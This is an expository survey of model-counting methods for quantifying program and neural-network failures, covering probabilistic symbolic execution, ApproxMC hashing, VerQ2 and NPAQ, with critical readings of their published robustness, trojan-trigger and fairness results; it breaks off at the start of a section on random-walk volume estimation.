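Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of numbers. Suppose two sensors supply 8-bit readings x and y, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a program handles them like this:

```
d = y - x
if x < 200: return OK
if d <= 0: return OK
fail
```

The symbolic execution engine starts with the symbols X and Y, and after the first line it records that d equals Y − X. At each branch it follows both outcomes and records the condition that leads to each. The conditions along one path, joined by AND, form its path condition. A solver checks the path condition at every branch, and the engine abandons a path if no input can satisfy its condition. This program has three possible paths.

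| Path | Path condition | Inputs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OK at the first test | X < 200 | 51,200 | 78.125% |
| OK at the second test | X ≥ 200 and Y − X ≤ 0 | 12,796 | 19.525% |
| Failure | X ≥ 200 and Y − X > 0 | 1,540 | 2.350% |

On the failing path, Y can take 55 values when X is 200, 54 when X is 201, and so on down to none when X is 255, for a total of 1,540 failing inputs. Dividing by the 65,536 possible inputs gives a failure probability of about 0.0235. If X is at least 200 in only 1% of runs, and the readings are otherwise uniform, the probability is about 0.0011.

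If a program has several failing paths, its probability of failure is the sum of their probabilities. *Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* (2020) explains that path conditions are disjoint, so the sum counts no input twice. Adding the probabilities of visits to a line of code can count an input twice, because one run may visit the line more than once. For example, if x is a uniformly random integer from 0 to 9 and a program tests whether x < 5 twice in one run, the two visits to the line that runs when the test passes each have probability 1/2. These add up to 1, although only half of all inputs reach the line.

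Geldenhuys, Dwyer and Visser introduced the method in *Probabilistic Symbolic Execution* (2012). Their tool analyses Java programs and uses LattE to count the integer solutions of each path condition. In one experiment they compared four programs that classify three side lengths as a scalene, isosceles or equilateral triangle, or as no triangle. For lengths from 0 to 2³⁰, three programs returned "scalene" with probability 0.499 and the fourth with probability 0.167. The printed code suggests that the fourth program contains a reversed comparison. This error makes it reject every valid scalene triangle and return "scalene" only when the second side is longer than the other two together, which happens for one sixth of all inputs. Geldenhuys and colleagues blame integer overflow, but two sides in this range almost never add up to more than a Java int can store. Each analysis took at most 10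 seconds, and the difference in probabilities revealed a fault without anyone having to know the correct values.

They also found a previously unknown bug by looking at the least likely paths through a binary tree library. One of these paths inserted a value and then deleted it three times. The last two deletions should have run on an empty tree, where the value to delete makes no difference, so they should not have made the path any less likely. The bug was that the library never deleted the root of the tree.

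Much of the method's speed comes from slicing. When the engine reaches a new branch, it ignores earlier conditions unconnected to the variables in that branch, which leaves a smaller counting problem. It also stores its counts for reuse. With both techniques, analysing sequences of four operations on a heap library took 57 seconds, compared with 414 seconds without slicing. A known bug in that library needs a sequence of 14 operations, which was too long for the tool, so the researchers had to fix the operations in advance and leave only their parameters symbolic.

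### Unexplored paths

A loop can create more paths than an engine can explore in the available time, and some conditions are too hard for the solver or the counter. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) describes an analysis that accounts for these missing paths by labelling each path as successful, failing or grey, where grey means that the path has not been fully explored. The total probability of the failing paths is a lower bound on the failure probability, and adding the probability of the grey paths gives an upper bound.

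Suppose the engine has finished only the path where x < 200 in the sensor program. The remaining 14,336 inputs are grey, so the failure probability is between 0 and 0.219. Once the engine finishes the other successful path, the upper bound falls to 0.0235. When it confirms that the last path fails, the lower bound rises to the same value.

The gap closes faster when more of the probability lies on short execution paths. If a loop continues with probability 1/2 after each pass, stopping after ten passes leaves less than 0.1% of the probability unexplored. If it continues with probability 0.99, about 90% is still unexplored at that point.

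One can sample from this probability rather than leave it as a gap. Ray and Thakkar's tool DiSE does this, using a solver where it can and random testing elsewhere. In their example, a fault can occur only for inputs of at least 50, which make up 0.57% of the input distribution. One solver call shows that the other 99.43% are safe, and DiSE then draws all its samples from the remaining region. In *Statistical Symbolic Execution with Informed Sampling*, Filieri, Păsăreanu and colleagues instead sample the program's symbolic paths at random.

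Ray and Thakkar tested DiSE on 126 C programs from a software verification competition. DiSE computed an exact reliability for 59 of them, and exhaustive symbolic exploration did so for 51. The median half-width of the reported interval was 0.0030 for DiSE and 0.043 for exhaustive exploration. Plain random testing had the smallest median, 0.0005, but never gave an exact value. These results apply to fairly simple integer programs, because the researchers excluded most of the original 601, including 158 with unsupported features such as pointers and 147 that ran for too long. They also had to choose the input distribution, because the competition doesn't supply one.

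DiSE's advantage over random testing is clearest when failures are rare and the task is to decide whether their probability is above or below a threshold close to the true value. In one experiment, the event had a probability of about 0.0067. DiSE needed about 520 runs to decide whether this was above or below the threshold, however close the threshold was. When the threshold was within 0.0005 of the true value, plain random testing had not reached a decision after 200,000 runs.

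### Failing assertions in C programs

Instead of following paths one at a time, a bounded model checker translates a whole program into one formula, with each loop unrolled up to a fixed number of passes. A single large count then replaces many small ones. The formula gives every intermediate value its own variable and requires at least one assertion (a condition the programmer expects to hold) to be false. For the sensor program, the constraints would be d = y − x, x ≥ 200 and d > 0. The number of failing inputs is then the projected count over the 16 bits of x and y, which is again 1,540.

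Projection is essential if the program also reads values that are not inputs. Suppose the sensor program reads an uninitialized byte that has no effect on the result. Each failing input would then correspond to 256 models, and an ordinary count would give 394,240 failures among 65,536 inputs. If the byte does affect the result, the projected count includes every input that fails for at least one value of the byte.

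Shaw and Meel (2025), in *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains*, describe how Teuber and Weigl used projected counting to find how many inputs make an assertion fail. Programs that use floating-point numbers lead to formulas that mix discrete and continuous values, and the solutions of these formulas are hard to count. Shaw and Meel's approximate counter finished 456 of 3,119 benchmark formulas of this kind (about 15%), compared with 83 for the previous best.

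### Information leakage

The limit on how many bits a program can leak depends only on how many outputs an observer can distinguish. If a secret s ranges from 0 to 255, a program that returns s mod 4 has four possible outputs, so it leaks at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A program that returns min(s, 3) also has four possible outputs and the same limit.

The remainder always narrows the secret down to 64 possibilities. The other program reveals the secret completely when s is 0, 1 or 2, but it returns 3 for the other 253 secrets, which reveals almost nothing, so it leaks only about 0.11 bits on average. Yet both programs raise an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one attempt from 1/256 to 4/256. The number of outputs therefore measures the risk from a single guess, while the average leakage also depends on how many secrets produce each output.

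Zhang and colleagues describe an automatic method for finding both. It groups the secrets that an observer cannot tell apart, then uses LattE to count the secrets in each group. Another tool combines bounded model checking with propositional model counting, and Zhang and colleagues report that it can evaluate methods for anonymizing images.

### Fairness of decision programs

Counting can also test a program for group fairness. Suppose a hiring program adds 64 points to the test score of anyone with a degree and invites applicants with a total of at least 160. If scores are uniform over the integers from 0 to 255, the program invites applicants with a degree at 160 of the 256 possible scores (62.5%) and applicants without a degree at 96 (37.5%).

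The program does not use an applicant's group as an input. But if 75% of group A and 25% of group B have degrees, it invites 56.25% of group A and 43.75% of group B. The ratio is 0.78, below the four-fifths threshold that US employment guidelines use as a sign of possible discrimination. To verify a requirement like this, an analyst adds a description of the population to the program and counts or measures the invited applicants in each group.

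The verdict depends on that description as much as on the program. If half of group B had degrees, the ratio would be 0.89 and the same program would pass. Zhang and colleagues note that counting can also assess the fairness of binarized networks.

### Decision trees and networks as C programs

The same methods apply to a trained classifier once it is written as code. A decision tree is a series of if-then-else statements, and a network is a series of sums and comparisons. *QuantifyML* (Usman, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2021) translates both into C. The bounded model checker CBMC turns the C program into a CNF formula, and an exact or approximate counter computes the projected count over the inputs. QuantifyML extends an earlier tool, MCML, which encodes binary decision trees directly. The two tools gave identical results on the same trees, but QuantifyML was slower because CBMC produces larger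 formulas.

The researchers trained classifiers to recognize properties of graphs with four nodes. A graph of this size is a table of 16 bits, so there are 65,536 possible inputs, and a formula defines the right answer for each. A decision tree trained to recognize non-strict partial orders scored 100% on its test set. Over all inputs, its accuracy was 97.2%, but its precision, the share of graphs it accepted that had the property, was only 10.7%. A network trained on the same data had a precision of 3.4%.

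These figures come from an exact count, but they measure the tree's performance on uniformly random graphs, which rarely have the property. Only 219 of the 65,536 graphs are non-strict partial orders, so even a small error rate on the others produces far more false acceptances than correct ones. If half the graphs in practice had the property, the same tree would have a precision of about 97%.

Usman and colleagues trained a decision tree on the MNIST handwritten digits and let each pixel change by at most one grey level. The smallest of the ten perturbation regions contained about 10²⁴⁸ images. The tree correctly classified 25% of the images in the region around a 2, 50% around a 6 and 66.67% around a 0. These fractions are probably so simple because only a few pixels are close enough to a threshold in the tree to affect the result.

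Random testing gave similar figures for most digits. But for the 4, robustness was 99.99% by counting and 63.58% by testing on 10,000 random images. Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference this large, so either one of the figures is wrong or they are for different sets of images. This discrepancy also weakens the researchers' claim that counting found rare failures around three other digits, where robustness was 99.99% by counting and 100% by testing.

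Neural networks were much harder for QuantifyML, which could not analyse networks for graphs with more than four nodes, or any network for images. Fixing 10% of the pixels roughly halved the size of the formula for the MNIST network, but the counters still couldn't process it in a reasonable time. For aircraft collision avoidance, the researchers had to train a four-layer network smaller than the standard ACAS Xu ones. An approximate counter took 14 to 68 minutes on each of eight safety properties, and timed out while counting violations of the ninth.

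For three of the nine properties, a test set of 162,096 inputs contained no relevant cases. According to the count, the network never satisfied one of these three properties. For another property, all 228 relevant test inputs were safe, but according to the count, only 73.56% of all relevant inputs were.

That percentage is hard to interpret. The totals of up to about 10⁹⁵ are consistent with five 64-bit inputs. If the inputs are floating-point numbers, the count gives much more weight to values near zero, since only about one in a thousand 64-bit floating-point numbers between 0 and 1 is above 1/2. The safe share of representable inputs could then be very different from the safe share of the input volume.

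### Misclassified inputs of quantized networks

Quantized networks avoid this problem because their possible values are evenly spaced. They store numbers in a fixed-point format with few bits, which suits small devices such as medical implants. With eight bits, four of them fractional, every value is a multiple of 1/16 between −8 and 7.9375. An input feature that ranges from −1 to 1 therefore has 33 possible values.

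In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues apply symbolic execution to quantized neural networks with a tool called VerQ2. The tool goes through the units in order and considers three cases for each hidden unit: its sum is too low and the output is 0, its sum is too high and the output is capped at the maximum of 7.9375, or its sum is in between.

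Multiplying two fixed-point numbers doubles the number of fractional bits, so the network has to round, and the tool must also reproduce that rounding. In the middle case, it introduces a whole number n for the rounded output in units of 1/16 and requires 16n − 8 ≤ s < 16n + 8, where s is the unrounded sum in units of 1/256. At the end of each path, it counts the inputs in the perturbation region that satisfy the path condition and receive the wrong label.

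An exact count for one patient is a poor basis for choosing a network, as a comparison of two networks that detect Parkinson's disease from 22 voice measurements shows. Network A has one hidden layer of 60 units, and network B has two of 15. When two of one patient's measurements could take any value, there were 1,089 possible inputs, of which A misclassified 12 and B 273. Over 11 perturbation regions, however, B was more robust on average, with a score of 0.954 against 0.904 for A.

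A larger experiment used 16 networks for the same task, each with one to three hidden layers and 15 to 70 hidden units in total. VerQ2 ran for up to 30 minutes on each of 10 regions per network. Within each region, 11 measurements could change by up to 0.2. In three examples that Downing and colleagues report, the regions each held between 2.9 and 3.9 billion inputs.

| Result | Regions | Average time with VerQ2 | Estimated time to test every input |
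|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count of zero | 114 | 56 seconds | 22 hours |
| Exact count above zero | 5 | 74 seconds | 25 hours |
| Lower bound on the count | 41 | 18 minutes | 25 hours |

VerQ2 is much faster than testing every input, but 114 of its 119 exact answers are zero, which an ordinary verifier could also have established. So many are zero partly because VerQ2 counts failures one at a time. It uses a solver to find one misclassified input, excludes that input and searches again, so the time grows with the number of failures. In one region it found all 374 failures, while in another it had found 10,179 when it stopped. Downing and colleagues chose this procedure because the alternatives were worse. LattE, for example, could not solve even simple cases from these networks within an hour.

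### Why networks have so many paths

Every input to a network passes through every unit, and each unit is another branch, whereas an ordinary program skips all later tests when it returns early. A ReLU network with n hidden units can therefore have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. VerQ2 uses three cases per unit, which raises the base to 3. Network B has only 30 hidden units and two outputs, but it can have up to 3³², or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵, combinations. Most are impossible, and in a small perturbation region many units never switch from one case to another. Downing and colleagues report that VerQ2 makes far fewer solver calls than this worst case.

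Slicing doesn't help much either, because it works when different branches depend on different variables, and in a fully connected network every unit in the first layer depends on all the inputs. Almost every path condition therefore involves all the changing inputs, and the counter cannot split it into smaller problems. A decision tree avoids both problems, because each input goes through only one test per level and each test usually involves a single feature. This is probably why QuantifyML could handle a tree with 784 pixels but not a graph network with more than 16 binary inputs.

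*The Case for Scalable Quantitative Neural Network Analysis* (Downing and Bultan, 2023) proposes combining symbolic counting with sampling for networks, as DiSE does for programs. Sampling quickly gives a usable estimate when failures are common, but it cannot distinguish a region with no failures from one with very few. Symbolic counting can make that distinction if the network is small enough for the analysis to finish.

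## Estimates by random hashing, and their use on binarized networks

Unlike VerQ2, random hashing can count a large number of failures without listing them one by one. It divides all the assignments at random into cells of nearly equal size, lists the models in one cell, and multiplies their number by the number of cells to estimate the total. The solver has to find only a few dozen models per cell, even if the formula has billions.

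Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1983 that hash functions and a satisfiability solver are enough to produce an (ε, δ) estimate. Baluta and colleagues note that his method needed too much computation at the time, and that practical tools appeared only in the 2000s. The leading tool is now ApproxMC, which Supratik Chakraborty, Kuldeep Meel and Moshe Vardi introduced in 2013.

### Halving the models

ApproxMC forms its cells with XOR constraints, also called parity constraints. Each constraint requires the number of true variables in some subset to be either odd or even. ApproxMC independently includes each variable in the subset with probability 1/2, and separately chooses odd or even with equal probability. Because of this last choice, any given model satisfies the constraint with probability exactly 1/2.

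The formula for the failing midpoints on the 4 × 4 grid, p ∧ (q ∨ r ∨ ¬s) ∧ (q ∨ ¬r ∨ s), has six models. The table shows four constraints that the coins could produce.

| Constraint | Models left | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An odd number of q and s are true | 3 | 6 |
| An odd number of q, r and s are true | 2 | 4 |
| q is true | 4 | 8 |
| p is false | 0 | 0 |

The estimates average 6 over all 32 possible constraints, but a single estimate can be far off when so few models are left. ApproxMC therefore adds constraints only until the cell has few enough models to list, usually dozens. Each constraint doubles the number of cells, so if 45 models satisfy the formula together with 10 random constraints, the estimate is 45 × 2¹⁰, or 46,080.

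A cruder method only checks whether any model is left. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (Li, Jiang and Xue, 2026) traces this idea to Valiant's work on formulas with a single model. After l constraints, some model probably remains if the formula has at least 4 × 2ˡ models, and probably none remains if it has fewer than 2ˡ/4. Between these limits, the check is uninformative. Listing the models in a larger cell takes more solver calls but gives a much more precise estimate.

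### Why independence between pairs is enough

The estimate is useful only if the number of models in the cell is usually close to its average. This would hold if each model satisfied the constraint independently of the others. But a random function with that property needs a coin flip for each of the 2ⁿ assignments, while an XOR constraint on n variables needs only n + 1 flips.

XOR constraints do link some models, such as the four failing midpoints in the last column of the grid. Every variable is true in an even number of these four models, so an even number of them always satisfies an XOR constraint, and knowing which of any three satisfy it tells us whether the fourth does.

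Any two models, however, satisfy the constraint independently, because they differ in at least one variable, and the coin for that variable determines whether their parities agree.

Pairwise independence is enough because the variance of a sum depends only on its individual terms and on pairs of terms. If a cell contains μ models on average, pairwise independence keeps the variance of that count below μ. With an average of 45, the standard deviation is less than about 6.7, or 15% of the average. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, then limits the probability of an error of 50% or more to about 9%. Larger cells are more reliable because the relative deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√μ.

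### From one cell to an (ε, δ) estimate

The permitted error ε determines how large the final cell can be. ApproxMC stops adding constraints once the number of remaining models falls below this threshold:

1 + 9.84 × (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) × (1 + 1/ε)²

The threshold is about 73 for ε = 0.8 and about 1,300 for ε = 0.1. This difference explains most of the extra time that greater precision takes. On three formulas, Baluta and colleagues found that counting took 16 times as long with ε = 0.1 as with ε = 0.8.

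ApproxMC begins by trying to list 73 models of the original formula. If there are fewer, it reports their exact number. Otherwise, it draws a sequence of random constraints and looks for the smallest number of them that leaves fewer than 73 models. Adding a constraint never adds models, so ApproxMC can use a form of binary search, and the number of solver calls grows logarithmically with the number of variables.

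One such round can still miss the permitted range. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an upper limit of 0.36 on the probability of this. ApproxMC therefore repeats the procedure with new constraints and reports the median. For δ = 0.2 it uses nine rounds. The median can fall outside the permitted range only if at least five of the nine rounds do, which has a probability of at most 0.19. Seven rounds would not be enough, since the limit would then be 0.22. An average would work less well than the median because one very inaccurate round could throw it far off.

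Tan and colleagues give a small example with a known answer. Two pigeons each occupy at least one of five holes, and no hole contains both, which can happen in 180 ways. Their run of ApproxMC found 46 models under two constraints and so returned 46 × 2² = 184. At ε = 0.8, the guarantee allows any estimate from 100 to 324.

If a network fails on fewer than 73 inputs in a region, ApproxMC reports the exact number. This matters for verification because a count of zero is as certain as a verifier's answer. Unlike plain random testing, ApproxMC can also count rare failures, because its solver searches for models directly.

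The XOR constraints only have to involve the variables of interest, which for a network are the input bits. With 100 input bits, each constraint contains about 50 variables, even if the formula has millions of helper variables. A 50-variable constraint would still need 2⁴⁹ clauses if written directly as clauses, so ApproxMC relies on CryptoMiniSat, a solver that treats XOR constraints as linear equations and solves them by elimination.

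### Formulas with real variables

Hashing also works when some of the variables are continuous, as long as the count concerns only discrete ones. Shaw and Meel's tool pact applies the hash constraints to the discrete variables and uses an SMT solver to find suitable values for the continuous ones. The result is a projected count over the discrete variables, not a volume.

The small network with violation density 5/16 shows the difference. Suppose the discrete variables select a cell of the 4 × 4 grid and the real variables give a point inside it. Six cells contain at least one failing point, so the projected count is 6. Dividing by 16 gives 0.375, which is only an upper bound on the violation density because two of the six cells fail in only half their area and pact counts each as a whole cell.

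pact's lead over the older tool by Chistikov and colleagues, 456 formulas to 83, says little about mixed formulas, since 2,912 of the 3,119 benchmarks combine bit-vectors (fixed-length strings of bits) only with arrays or unspecified functions, and contain no continuous values. Of the 207 formulas with real or floating-point numbers, pact finished 155 and the older tool 71. On the 65 that include real variables, the older tool finished none and pact finished 31.

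Shaw and Meel also tested hash functions based on multiplication. One of these can split the assignments into 17 cells at once instead of two, which reduces the number of constraints needed. But multiplication is hard for SMT solvers, and the two versions of pact that used it finished only 33 and 40 formulas. XOR constraints did better largely because CryptoMiniSat has special methods for them.

On 64 formulas with known counts, pact with XOR constraints had an average relative error of 0.03 and a maximum of 0.26, well below the 0.8 that its guarantee allows. Most of these formulas had between 100 and 500 models, because only nine of the larger ones could be counted exactly. Formulas with so few models need only a few constraints, so these results are weaker evidence of accuracy on very large counts.

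### Counts that a program can check

The (ε, δ) guarantee is a theorem about an algorithm, so it doesn't cover programming errors. To address this, Tan and colleagues proved the theorem in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and modified ApproxMC to produce a certificate for each run.

For every round, the certificate gives the number of constraints m and two lists of models. The first contains at least 73 models that satisfy all but the last constraint, which shows that stopping earlier would have been wrong. The second contains all the models in the final cell. The checker can test each listed model directly, but it also needs a proof that the second list is complete. Each round needs only one such proof, however many variables the formula has.

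Tan and colleagues tested the checker on 1,896 counting problems. Given the same time and memory as the counter, it confirmed 84.7% of the certificates that the counter produced. The work also uncovered several previously unreported errors. CryptoMiniSat had a bug in its handling of XOR constraints, the random bits were slightly biased, and ApproxMC could enter an infinite loop on certain random seeds. One step in the published proof also holds only for ε up to 1.

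A certified count can still be wrong with probability up to δ, because an unlucky draw of constraints produces a valid certificate for a bad estimate. The random bits also have to come from a trusted source, since anyone free to choose them could search for a draw that gives a misleading count.

### Turning a binarized network into a formula

Baluta and colleagues use ApproxMC in NPAQ, their counting tool for binarized networks. NPAQ first removes the real numbers from the network. The weights are +1 or −1, but each unit also adds a real constant and rescales the result before taking its sign.

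One unit in their example has three inputs, all with weight +1. It outputs +1 when 0.8 × (x1 + x2 + x3 − 1.63) + 2 is at least 0, which means x1 + x2 + x3 is at least −0.87. Each input is +1 or −1, so the sum can only be −3, −1, 1 or 3, and the condition holds exactly when at least two of the inputs are +1. A condition of the form "at least c of these n are true" is called a cardinality constraint. Every hidden unit is exactly equivalent to a cardinality constraint, in which an input with weight −1 counts as true when its value is −1.

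The second step is to translate the cardinality constraints into CNF. NPAQ does this with sorting networks, which consist of comparators that each take two bits and output the larger one first. Once all n bits are sorted with the true ones in front, at least c of them are true exactly when the bit in position c is true.

This translation can make the count wrong. For example, the constraint that x1 and x3 are both true can be encoded with a single comparator, with outputs y1 and y2, and the condition that y2 is true. The compact encoding omits clauses that this condition doesn't need, which leaves y1 free to be true or false, so the CNF formula has two models while the original constraint has one. A satisfiability solver would still give the right answer, since both formulas have a model. But a formula for a whole network can contain many such free variables, each of which may double the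 number of models for some inputs and not for others.

Projecting onto x1 and x3 removes the error. Both models of the CNF formula assign the same values to these variables, so the projected count is 1. Baluta and colleagues prove that projection gives the correct count if every model of the original formula extends to a model of the encoding, and every model of the encoding gives a model of the original when the helper variables are ignored. They call such an encoding "equi-witnessable". They also prove that such encodings can be joined by AND if they share no helper variables, so NPAQ can translate the units one at a time.

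Their proof that the inputs determine every helper variable covers the units' outputs but not the bits inside the sorting networks. A plain counter could therefore overcount the solutions of the final CNF formula, even though it would count those of the cardinality constraints correctly.

### Counting adversarial inputs

Baluta and colleagues trained 84 binarized networks with between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. Some classify MNIST digits, reduced to 10 × 10 images with black or white pixels. The others predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The properties the researchers tested produced 1,056 formulas, the largest with about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses. NPAQ finished 1,025 of them, or 97.1%, within 24 hours each.

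The main robustness test used four digit-recognition networks and 30 test images. For each image, it counted the inputs with a few flipped pixels that changed the network's decision. The first column of results covers all inputs with up to two flipped pixels, while the percentages in the other columns match regions with exactly three, four or five.

| Hidden units per layer | Accuracy | Up to 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
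|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 561 (11.1%) | 26,631 (16.5%) | 685,415 (17.5%) | 16.8 million (22.3%) |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 789 (15.6%) | 35,156 (21.7%) | 928,964 (23.7%) | 21.0 million (27.9%) |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 518 (10.3%) | 24,015 (14.9%) | 638,530 (16.3%) | 18.1 million (24.0%), 4 timeouts |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 664 (13.2%) | 25,917 (16.0%), 1 timeout | 830,129 (21.2%), 4 timeouts | 29.1 million (38.7%), 17 timeouts |

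The study's ranking of these networks doesn't match the table. Baluta and colleagues conclude that the network with one hidden layer has the fewest adversarial inputs for up to five flips, but the network with layers of 100 and 50 units has fewer in every column except the last. They also conclude that the deepest network has the most, but the one with layers of 50 and 20 units has more in every column except the last.

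Both conclusions therefore depend on the results for five flips, which are the least complete. For the deepest network, NPAQ finished only 13 of the 30 images. The other 17 could have any violation density, so the average over all 30 could be from 16.8% to 73.4%. For the network with layers of 100 and 50 units, the range is 20.8% to 34.2%. Both ranges include the single-layer network's 22.3%, so the ranking is undetermined even if every finished count is exact.

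The error guarantee is also too loose for these comparisons. NPAQ used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. If a single count is reported as 561, the true value could be anywhere from 312 to 1,010, and if it is reported as 789, anywhere from 438 to 1,420. Two such ranges overlap unless the estimates differ by a factor of more than 1.8², or 3.24, and no two networks in the table differ by that much for the same number of flips. The guarantee for an average over 30 images is weaker still, because each true count has up to a 20% chance of lying outside its range, by an unknown amount.

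The actual errors were probably much smaller, as they were for pact, so the choice of images may matter more. Baluta and colleagues report averages without a measure of spread, and the counts vary a great deal. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* that 125 of the study's 960 robustness formulas had no models. A yes-or-no verifier would have reported a failure for the other 835, or 87% of cases. This is a good argument for counting, but it also shows how unevenly the adversarial inputs are distributed.

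A simpler method, running the network on every perturbed input, could have given exact answers for the robustness experiments. There are only 5,051 ways to flip up to two of 100 pixels, and 75,287,520 ways to flip exactly five. The largest network has roughly 51,000 weights, so running it on all 75 million inputs takes about 4 trillion weight operations. An ordinary processor can handle 64 one-bit weights at once, which reduces this to about 60 billion steps. That should take minutes on a single core, while NPAQ failed to finish 21 of these cases in 24 hours. Random hashing is therefore unnecessary for the robustness results, including all 960 formulas that later researchers have used as a benchmark, but it is essential for the attack and fairness experiments, whose input spaces are far too large to enumerate.

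### Networks trained on adversarial inputs

Adversarial training adds deliberately perturbed images to the training data to make a network more robust. Earlier work had suggested that binarized networks might be more robust without it. Baluta and colleagues tested this with two methods of adversarial training. One generates the perturbed images in advance and adds them to the training set. The other generates them during training and replaces half the images in each batch with them.

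They applied both methods to all four architectures and counted adversarial inputs with up to two flipped pixels after one and five rounds of training. This gave 16 comparisons with the original networks.

| Hidden units per layer | Original | In advance, 1 round | In advance, 5 rounds | During training, 1 round | During training, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 561 | 942 | 776 | 615 | 960 |
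| 50, 20 | 789 | 1,063 | 1,249 | 664 | 932 |
| 100, 50 | 518 | 639 | 431 | 961 | 804 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 664 | 607 | 890 | 549 | 619 |

The original network had fewer adversarial inputs in 11 of the 16 comparisons. Baluta and colleagues take this as confirmation of the earlier claim, but the support is weak. If each comparison were a fair coin flip, at least 11 would favour the original about one time in ten, and the comparisons are not independent, since each original network appears in four of them. The largest difference, between 518 and 961, is a factor of 1.86, again well below the 3.24 that the guarantee requires.

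The results suggest that adversarial training gave these networks no large and consistent benefit. They may not apply to other networks, because the images were small and training lasted at most five rounds.

### Hidden triggers

A trojan attack trains a network to give an answer the attacker chose whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called a trigger. Attackers and researchers usually measure the attack's success on a test set of ordinary images with the trigger added. Baluta and colleagues instead counted successes over all possible images that contain the trigger. The trigger left 96 pixels free, so there were 2⁹⁶ such images.

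They attacked each of the four architectures with five target digits and saved every network at three stages of training, which gave 60 networks. In one network with a single hidden layer, the attack worked on 77.7% of the test images but on only 0.19% of all images with the trigger. In another with the same architecture, the figures were 74.2% and 70.31%.

The second result also shows how ApproxMC reached its estimate. If 45 models remain after 90 constraints, ApproxMC reports a share of 45/64, or 70.31%. The nearest other shares it can report with 90 constraints are 68.75% and 71.88%.

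The permitted error is far too small to explain the gap between 0.19% and 77.7%, but the two figures describe different kinds of images. Nearly all of the 2⁹⁶ images look like random noise, whereas an attacker would normally add the trigger to a recognizable digit, so the test set is the better guide to such an attack. The count measures whether the network has learned to react to the trigger whatever surrounds it, and this first network clearly has not.

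For 10 of the 20 combinations of architecture and target, the two measures also disagree on which stage of training gives the strongest attack. Some of these disagreements rest on small differences. In one case, the shares at the three stages were 26.56%, 19.92% and 18.75%, which are too close to rank under the guarantee.

### Changing one attribute of a person

For the fairness test, NPAQ placed two copies of a network that predicts income from census data in one formula, and gave both the same 66-bit record except for one sensitive attribute. The formula also specifies how the two outputs must compare, so the count gives the share of records for which changing the attribute raises the predicted income, lowers it or has no effect. On average over four networks and three attributes, the prediction changed for about 19% of records.

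| Hidden units per layer | Married to divorced: raised / lowered | Female to male: raised / lowered | White to Black: raised / lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00% / 10.78% | 9.13% / 2.07% | 5.57% / 9.16% |
| 50, 20 | 4.09% / 20.07% | 18.69% / 6.58% | 14.34% / 8.63% |
| 100, 50 | 4.37% / 21.93% | 9.34% / 12.11% | 6.24% / 18.58% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 3.81% / 13.75% | 5.84% / 10.19% | 5.84% / 10.35% |

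The guarantee supports some of these differences. The two shares differ by a factor of more than 3.24 in all four networks for marital status, in only the first network for gender, and in none for race. Even where the ranges do not overlap, the guarantee gives only a 60% probability that both estimates are within them.

These results also allow a check on NPAQ's actual accuracy, because it estimated the raised, lowered and unchanged shares separately, and the three should add up to 100%. The totals range from 98.4% to 103.05%, so the errors in the largest shares were probably a few per cent, unless errors cancelled out. Baluta and colleagues' tests with different values of ε also suggest that the errors were small. For three census formulas, the estimates at ε = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 differed by at most about 11%.

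Baluta and colleagues write that a change from married to divorced moves the predicted income from low to high. This appears to be backwards, because their table shows the opposite if it is read the way they read it for gender.

As with the hiring program, the shares depend on the assumed population. NPAQ weights every permitted combination of the 66 bits equally, even if no such person could exist, and Baluta and colleagues leave weighted counting for future work.

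### What has improved since

The main improvement has been to stop translating the units into CNF. Yang and colleagues extended CryptoMiniSat and ApproxMC to work with cardinality constraints directly. For each unit, the solver tracks how many of the counted inputs are true and how many are undecided. If a unit needs two true inputs out of three and its output has to be false, the solver can set the other two inputs to false as soon as one is true. Without sorting networks, the units need no helper variables, so the formula stays small.

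They tested this on the 960 robustness formulas with the same ε and δ, and required a checked certificate for every answer. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, the new counter produced fully certified results for 86% of the formulas. The best earlier method with certificates did so for 4%, and Yang and colleagues report that the new counter was 218 times as fast. NPAQ's 97.1% is not comparable, because NPAQ had 24 hours per formula and produced no certificates. Certification was useful again, because it revealed a bug in the new solver that made it draw wrong conclusions from some units.

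This makes counting faster and more trustworthy, but the networks are the same as in 2019. The largest has 400 hidden units and takes images of 100 black or white pixels. Yang and colleagues describe earlier solver-based methods as limited to toy-sized networks with hundreds of units and a few layers. Jia and Rinard's solver, which also handles cardinality constraints directly, has answered the yes-or-no question for binarized networks with thousands of units.

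Hashing is harder to apply to ordinary networks, because the solver has to reason about real or floating-point arithmetic in every unit. The results for pact on mixed formulas come from general SMT benchmarks, not from networks. Even if such a solver were fast enough, hashing on discrete variables would count grid cells or representable inputs. Measuring the volume of a failing region directly requires a different kind of random method.

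## Estimating volumes with random walks

The simplest random method for estimating a volume is to enclose the region in a box, draw random points from the box and count how many land in the region. This works poorly in high dimensions because even a simple shape can fill very little of its box. A disc fills 79% of the square around it, and a ball fills 52% of the cube around it. In 10 dimensions the ball's share falls to 0.25%, and in 20 dimensions it is about one part in 40 million. Estimating that last share to within about 10% requires around 100 points to land in the ball, which means drawing about 4 billion points. Zhang and colleagues point out that the number of points needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

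Faster methods use random walks inside the region. They require the region to be convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Polytopes are convex, so these methods apply to each linear piece of a network's failing region, though usually not to the whole region at once.

### A chain of nested bodies

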